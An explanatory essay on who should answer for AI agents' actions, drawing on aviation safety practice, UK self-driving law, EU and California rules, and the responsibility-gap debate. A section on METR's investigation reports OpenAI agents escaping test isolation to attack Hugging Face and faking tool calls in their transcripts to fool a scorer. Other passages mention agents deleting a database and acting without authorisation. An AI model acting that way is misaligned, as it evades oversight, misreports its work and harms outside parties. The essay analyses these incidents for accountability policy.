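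People who share a decision with a machine may feel as responsible as those who share it with another person. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reports an experiment using a version of the dictator game, in which players decide how to divide money with someone who has no say. Participants decided jointly with either a human or a machine, and the type of partner made no difference to how responsible or guilty they felt. The result may not apply to a clerk who approves an agent's recommendations all day, because the game is much simpler than that job and gives the human a more equal role.

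### Why aviation separates investigation from punishment

If the person closest to an accident tends to get blamed, that person has good reason to say as little as possible about it. Aviation deals with this by separating safety investigations from punishment. Under the international standard, the sole purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Police and courts can still investigate the same event, but are supposed to do so separately.

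Confidential reporting extends this idea to mistakes that did no harm. In the United States, NASA runs a system for pilots, controllers and other aviation workers:

1. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, sends a report to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.
2. NASA removes the strip with the pilot's name, stamps it with the date and sends it back as proof of the report.
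3. Analysts remove other identifying details, add the report to a public database and warn the authorities about urgent hazards.
4. If the Federal Aviation Administration learns of the mistake from another source, the pilot can show the strip. The regulator then normally waives the fine or suspension, provided that the pilot reported within ten days, acted inadvertently and has no recent violations.

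The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Reports can be worth more than penalties. Suppose pilots misread a new cockpit display 500 times a year, one misreading in 1,000 causes a crash, and the manufacturer needs 20 reports to recognise the problem. If pilots report one misreading in ten, the manufacturer recognises the problem after 200 misreadings, or about five months, with 0.2 crashes expected by then. If fear of punishment reduces reporting to one in 100, recognising it takes 2,000 misreadings, or four years, with two crashes expected.

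Punishment might also make pilots more careful. If they misread the display half as often, it takes eight years to collect the 20 reports, but the expected number of crashes before the manufacturer finds out is still two, because the extra care delays both the crashes and the discovery. This argument assumes the manufacturer can fix the display. If it can't, a lasting reduction in misreadings would be better than more reports.

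Such protection can, however, shield people who were negligent. A pilot who takes careless risks may present them as honest mistakes, and a company may talk about learning from an accident to avoid answering for years of neglect. Excluding crimes and deliberate violations helps, but someone still has to decide whether an act was an honest mistake or serious negligence. Victims' families also have a legitimate interest in seeing people held to account, which a safety recommendation doesn't satisfy.

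The objection is strongest against protection for organisations. A pilot who reports a mistake gives the authorities information they might never have obtained otherwise, while a company usually has records that investigators can demand. It seems reasonable to protect a clerk who reports approving refunds without reading them, but not a manager who reads 50 such reports and changes nothing.

Separation also works only if people trust the investigators. A critic of the official Angrois investigation told the newspaper Ara that the accident commission had put "100% blame" on the driver. The commission's recommendations did go beyond the driver's conduct. The critic was appealing against a finding that the investigation had been independent, hoping to get a new investigation.

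### An independent investigation at OpenAI

AI companies have no equivalent of an established air accident investigator. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) may be the closest so far. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents meant to be isolated during a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

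Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice so it could answer questions and provide more data. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

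OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report contained more than 100. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day.

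The scope of METR's report left out much of what a crash investigator would want to know about the people involved. OpenAI had already found agents misusing the same internal software in early July, and it paused some tests, made changes and approved a restart on July 7, shortly before the attack. METR records this sequence, but OpenAI's own investigation process and planned remedies were outside the scope. The report is therefore much more informative about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI's managers should have let them run.

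There was so much material that METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and they tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR could not rule out that the agents doing the reading had been deceptive. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called this method unacceptable if models might be cooperating against their investigators, and also objected that METR had no access to the internal model responsible for about 95% of the activity. People could not have read the material without AI in the time available, so the practical remedy is probably to allow more time and have an unrelated model do the reading.

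An AI agent's records may be no more candid than a pilot's testimony, even though the agent has no career to protect. Many of the agents whose transcripts METR examined expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts and reject solutions obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the record. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, although all those METR found were small tests and easy to spot. The scorer did not check transcripts. Penalizing a model during training when its cheating is detected may thus create a problem similar to the one confidential reporting is meant to solve, but it would be much harder to make a model believe a promise not to punish it.

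METR also faced a conflict that aviation investigators mostly avoid. It acknowledges it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Air accident investigators have legal powers to examine wreckage and question witnesses, so they don't need an airline's goodwill to investigate its next crash.

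METR has called for deeper independent investigations, according to The Decoder, which would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the company's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first. Confidential reports from employees would also help, since the people who approve a restart or notice a strange log entry may know things that don't appear in any transcript.

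## Rules that settle in advance who answers

After an accident, the people involved have good reasons to say that someone else was responsible. Aviation regulators try to prevent this by requiring each airline to name one responsible senior person in advance, and that person must have enough control over the company to keep it safe.

### The accountable manager

In Britain this person is the *accountable manager*. Under the CAA's *ORO.GEN.210 Personnel requirements*, a rule from the country's Civil Aviation Authority, the accountable manager must have the authority to ensure that the airline can pay for its activities and carry them out as the regulations require. The American equivalent is the *accountable executive*. The US federal regulations, in eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015), set four conditions for this person, who must:

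- be the final authority over the airline's operations
- control the money those operations require
- control the staff they require
- keep ultimate responsibility for how safe they are

The first three conditions are about authority and the fourth is about responsibility. Despite the word "accountable", the rule mainly creates a duty beforehand and leaves punishment to other laws. Suppose an airline's head of maintenance needs two more engineers to finish inspections on time, and the finance director refuses to pay for them. Without the rule, the head of maintenance might answer for inspections that nobody had time to do. Under the rule, somebody with power over the budget also answers for the inspections, and can face consequences for refusing the money.

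Several trade associations objected, wanting the safety manager to be responsible for putting the system into practice, and the aircraft maker Bombardier wanted to divide the tasks among several executives (FAA, 2015). The FAA let airlines delegate the daily work but kept the requirement for a single identifiable person who can direct the airline's activities and allocate resources. It also said that a contract with an outside supplier does not relieve the airline of its duties.

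The rule is less strict about ability. For British maintenance companies, the CAA's *AMC1 145.A.30(a) Personnel requirements* says the accountable manager should in most cases be the chief executive and does not necessarily need technical knowledge. Anyone else in the role needs direct access to the chief executive and enough funding. The technical ability has to come from the level below. The CAA's *GM1 145.A.30(c) Personnel requirements* calls for one nominated person per function, with a direct line to the accountable manager and a responsibility that is not "diluted into the various levels of management". For manufacturers, however, the CAA's *GM 21.A.145(c)(1) Approval requirements* says the accountable manager should have sufficient knowledge.

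This arrangement depends on people reporting problems to those above them. At Boeing, even the 737 MAX's chief project engineer did not know that MCAS relied on a single vane, so a named executive two levels higher might not have known either. The American rule did not cover aircraft manufacturers such as Boeing until the FAA extended it in 2024, and existing manufacturers have until May 28, 2027 to comply. It is hard to tell how many accidents the rule prevents, because airlines adopted it along with the rest of a larger safety system.

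### When the car is driving

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies similar reasoning to self-driving cars. Every car the government authorises must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car can still drive itself safely and legally. The company needs a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do this, and it is named in a public register.

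A car passes the Act's test only if nobody has to watch it and be ready to intervene at once. A manufacturer therefore can't get a car authorised as self-driving and then rely on an attentive human to catch its mistakes.

The person in the driving seat is the *user-in-charge*, whose liability changes in steps that Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out:

1. While the car drives itself, the user commits no offence through the way it drives.
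2. If the car needs the user to take over, it issues a demand. It must allow enough time for this and drive safely in the meantime.
3. A user who takes over answers for their own driving. They don't answer for an offence that results from something the car did earlier, unless they also drove worse than a careful and competent driver would have in the circumstances.
4. If the time runs out, the user loses the protection. But the car must still deal safely with a user who has not responded, and the user doesn't answer for an offence that results from its failure to do so.

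The third step would have suited the pilots of Air France 447, who were given fully working controls but had very little idea what was wrong. The protection doesn't extend to the driver's own condition, so it would not help someone who was drunk. Under the Act, users also keep their protection if they could not reasonably have known that the government had suspended the car's authorisation. This avoids the problem at Überlingen, where responsibility moved without the controller knowing.

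The company is held responsible in different ways from a driver. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the government may change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information it must provide, with penalties of up to 14 years in prison for offences connected with a death or serious injury. Senior managers who consent to the main offence are also guilty of it. These rules match responsibility to authority and ability fairly well, because the company can correct the software and knows more than anyone else about how it fails.

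Most of the Act is not yet in force. In July, the law firm Simmons & Simmons reported in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) that permits for taxi-like and bus-like services had been available since May 15, but that much of the rest of the Act still depended on further regulations. Limits on advertising cars as "self-driving" start on January 7, 2027. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* aims to implement the Act in 2027, so British drivers should not count on the protection yet.

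### What the law requires for AI agents

Tool-using agents have no equivalent of the authorised self-driving entity. Who answers for them depends on several laws written for different purposes, and on ordinary negligence and contract law.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the inequality between responsibility, authority and ability. A company that deploys a high-risk system, for instance to screen job applicants or assess credit, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider must design the system so that these people can understand its limits and stop it. The duty falls on the two companies, which can be fined, and not on the overseer. This is sensible, since the companies decide how much time and information the overseer gets. (Whether trained overseers then catch the errors is a separate question.)

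The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. The duty may therefore not yet apply to an accident in late 2026. It would probably not help the refund shop's clerk anyway, because paying refunds is not on the list of high-risk uses.

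The revised EU Product Liability Directive is mostly about providers. It covers products, including software, put on the market after December 9, 2026. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court may presume one. The manufacturer also answers for defects that its later updates introduce. But the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, not loss of data used for professional purposes, so a European company in PocketOS's position could not use it to recover the cost of its deleted database.

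Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI did so autonomously. They may still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it or share the fault with somebody else. The law therefore stops them from blaming the agent but does not settle which of them should answer for the harm. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, the makers of the coding tool and the model, the cloud provider and Crane could all still have blamed each other.

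A Canadian tribunal had rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and noted that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its site, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page more than another. It awarded about C$650 in damages. The result seems fair, because Air Canada had the authority to correct or remove the chatbot and could have checked its answers. However, the decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave advice.

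In a much larger case, California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI is an unusually clear defendant because it had authority over every stage. It built the models, designed the test and approved the restart shortly before the attack, and it could at least have kept the test switched off until the earlier misuse was better understood. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have foreseen this attack, and no court has ruled on that yet.

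In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, Vogel (2026) mentions a proposal in Congress by Senators Hawley and Murphy that would apply the federal law against hacking to companies that build or run AI agents if their agents recklessly caused damage.

Applied to the refund shop, these rules give quite different answers for similar accidents:

| What the agent does | Who would probably bear the loss | Why |
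|---|---|---|
| Promises a customer a refund that the shop's policy does not allow | The shop | The reasoning in *Moffatt* |
| Deletes a customer's private photos because of a software defect | The provider | The EU directive |
| Deletes the shop's order records because of the same defect | The shop, unless its contract says otherwise | The directive excludes professional data |
| Pays $480 for a coffee machine that nobody returned | The shop, unless it recovers the money from the customer | No outsider has suffered harm |

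The clerk is not in the table because these rules mostly divide losses between companies and the people they harm. They do little to stop the shop from paying for the coffee machine and then dismissing the clerk.

### Four views of who should answer

One view is that the deployer should answer, because it chose the task, granted the permissions and takes the profit, and because a victim can usually identify it. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more theoretical version, the *Downstream Principle*, which holds that whoever receives an offer or an instruction chooses whether to accept it. A language model can propose deleting a database, but the agent's software has to accept the proposal and send the request, so under this principle the agent's owner is ultimately responsible.

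The principle applies to tool providers as well as deployers, because a tool is downstream of the agent. Railway's system accepted the request to delete PocketOS's database, and on this reasoning Railway answers for how it had configured that access. But the principle assumes that whoever is downstream can make a real choice. Burgess notes that users often accept terms "with only half a thought", but still treats acceptance as a transfer of responsibility. A small shop has no way to inspect a model and little chance of negotiating the terms.

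The argument for holding the provider responsible is that it can correct a flaw once for everyone. Suppose 2,000 shops use an agent that misreads return dates. If each shop builds its own check for $1,000, they spend $2 million in total, while the provider might correct the model for $100,000. The provider has more reason to do so if it pays for the mistakes. It also sees failures across many customers, whereas one shop may see only a single odd refund. However, the provider can't see that a shop has left a token with unrestricted access in an unrelated file. If it had to pay for that kind of mistake too, it would pass the cost on to all its customers, including shops that had been careful.

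A third option is for liability to follow control. This fits the inequality best, and the British rules for self-driving cars show that it can work when one party clearly has control at any moment. With AI agents, control is usually divided between the model, the permissions, the instructions and the tools, so a victim might spend years finding out whom to sue. This rule could also reward companies for giving up control, because a provider with no way to stop its agents would answer for less than one that had built a stop button. Courts would therefore have to consider the control a company could reasonably have kept, as well as the control it had.

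The fourth view is that victims shouldn't have to wait for the argument about blame to be settled. An insurer compensates them first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. Britain already has this arrangement for self-driving cars under a 2018 Act. An insurer can also charge more for an agent with 40 permissions than for one with three.

Insurance works best when accidents are independent. If 10,000 shops each have a 1% chance per year of losing $50,000 to an agent's mistake, an insurer expects about 100 claims a year, or $5 million. If all the shops instead use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, on average once in 100 years, the expected cost is still $5 million a year, but the insurer owes $500 million all at once. Insurance also compensates people without punishing anyone, which may not satisfy the families of people killed in an accident.

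These views conflict less than they seem to, because one rule can decide who pays the victim first and another who bears the final cost. A reasonable combination would let the victim claim from the deployer or its insurer, which could then recover from the provider any losses caused by things only the provider controlled. Contracts could settle much of this beforehand, but often don't. Vogel, who heads the non-profit EqualAI, describes a simulated crisis in which senior executives worked through an agent's failure at a company EqualAI had invented. The company's vendor contracts did not cover who answers for an agent's errors. Because the case was fictional, it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

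### Is there a responsibility gap?

All four views assume that somebody can fairly answer for what an agent does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned this in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The argument goes roughly like this:

1. We hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do.
2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither of them could predict.
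3. They then lack the control that would make it fair to hold them responsible.
4. Society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) finds a similar gap in criminal law. A user might give an agent a lawful goal, and the agent might hire people through an online platform to do small jobs that add up to a crime. The user did not intend the crime, the hired people may know nothing about it, and the agent cannot legally have criminal intent. A court may therefore be unable to convict anyone, even if each contributed something. Krook proposes holding users strictly liable for running commonly known risks and developers strictly liable for harm to the public. *Strict liability* requires no proof of intent or negligence.

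Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the gap does not exist. On this view, responsibility is a flexible set of practices, such as asking for an explanation, criticising someone's conduct and demanding that they put things right. People have adapted these practices to children, animals and companies, and can adapt them to machines and the people around them. If one practice makes no sense in a given case, another may still make sense.

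The dispute is partly about what "responsible" means, but it has practical consequences. If Matthias is right, making a company pay may still be good policy, but it would often be unfair to punish an individual for the machine's act, and wrong for a court to convict the nearest person merely because somebody ought to be guilty. If Tigard is right, talk of a gap may give companies an excuse, and investigators should look harder for the people whose choices mattered.

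Matthias's second step seems too strong for most accidents with agents, because foreseeing the kind of harm is usually enough to make someone answerable for it. If the refund agent gets 0.5% of its 1,200 daily refunds wrong, the shop can expect about six errors a day, even though it can't predict which refunds will be wrong. The shop can fairly answer for running a system with that error rate, much as an employer answers for the ordinary mistakes of its staff.

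The argument is stronger for new kinds of failure, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which few people would have expected. There may be a gap in blame for that attack, but it would not remove the duty to pay for the damage. The gap would also be temporary, because a company that has seen one such attack can hardly call the next one unforeseeable.

### Owners, identities and logs

Companies can do some of this work themselves by recording who owns each agent, giving it an identity other systems can check, and logging what it does. In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which asks companies to limit an agent's access in advance, divide responsibility clearly between the people involved, and give agents identities that can be traced to a person or department. In February, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on a possible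 project on identifying agents, authorising them and recording their actions. It was a concept paper, so companies could not yet follow it as a standard.

Knowing who owns an agent does not establish what the owner authorised or who should pay for what the agent does. Vogel reports that large banks found personal AI agents operating inside customers' online accounts, and that one agent phoned a bank to file a complaint without authorisation. With a verifiable identity, the bank could know that it was dealing with software and whose software it was, but it would still need to know whether the customer had approved the complaint. In another case, an investor asked an assistant to look for available restaurant tables, and it booked one, which led to a $200 cancellation fee. Everybody knew whose assistant it was, but that did not settle who should pay the fee.

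The log also has to show who gave the instruction. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, quote a health-care employee who said that someone with access to patient records could create an agent and share it with a colleague without that access. If the colleague reads a patient's file through the agent, a log that records only the credential identifies the wrong person. A useful entry would record the colleague who asked, the agent, its owner, the credential, the file and any approval.

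There are few reliable figures on how common these measures are. Elsayed and Jones interviewed ten practitioners, and nearly all considered an inventory of agents a necessary first step. In their survey of 370 executives, 76% rated audit trails as critical or highly critical. The survey measures what executives want, and the researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. In EqualAI's simulated crisis, the fictional company's logs lacked the detail needed to reconstruct what the agent had done, and people had "assumed rather than assigned" responsibility for oversight.

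Vogel also cites a public record kept by Manifold, a security company, which lists 59 incidents with agents since July 2025. Security controls detected only 11 of them, and half of the 59 took at least 70 days to come to light. Manifold also has a commercial interest, and its list omits incidents that nobody has noticed. But if the delay is close to typical, a company that deletes its logs after a month will often have none left to examine when an incident is discovered. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months.

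### An owner who cannot change anything

A company could do all this and still treat its employees unfairly. Suppose the refund shop's manager lists the clerk as the agent's owner in a new inventory but gives the clerk no more power over it than before. This makes the clerk's double bind worse, because the company now has a document showing that the refunds were the clerk's responsibility.

The four conditions for an accountable executive make a good test of whether ownership is real:

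| Condition in aviation | For the owner of an AI agent | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Final authority over operations | Can reduce the agent's permissions or stop it without asking the team that benefits from it | The owner notices the danger and has to wait |
| Control of money | Can pay for tests, backups and a link to the warehouse | The owner knows the remedy but can't buy it |
| Control of staff | Can assign enough people to check the agent's work | One clerk gets 24 seconds per refund |
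| Ultimate responsibility | Answers for the agent's overall performance | Everyone assumes that someone else does |

A junior employee won't meet all of these, and giving every owner control of a budget would be strange. Aviation has the same problem and solves it with two levels of responsibility. For agents, the lower-level owner would know the system and could stop it or narrow its permissions, while a senior executive would control the money and the staff. If the owner asks for a warehouse link and the executive refuses, the executive should answer for the refunds that the link would have caught. A written record of the refusal would help a great deal.

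The British Act also lets regulators require a self-driving company to nominate an individual who is responsible for its safety information and can be prosecuted if that information is false. The individual must consent to the nomination and has a defence if they took all reasonable precautions. An agent's owner should similarly be able to refuse the role, and should not be blamed if they did everything their authority allowed. The right to refuse protects an employee less if they would lose their job for using it.

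Even an owner with enough authority may have too many agents to review. If a company has 3,000 agents and ten owners, each owner has 300. Spending 15 minutes a month reviewing each agent's permissions would take 75 hours, nearly half of the owner's working time. An owner who skips the reviews has authority but can't use it, so the company should appoint more owners or run fewer agents.

A company can reasonably name an owner before these conditions are met, because someone has to receive the alarm when an agent misbehaves. An abandoned agent with a working credential is also worse than one whose owner has to ask for help. But the company should treat the named person only as a contact until it has given them the power to change something. The shop could list the clerk as the contact for strange refunds and the manager who set the $500 limit as the owner.
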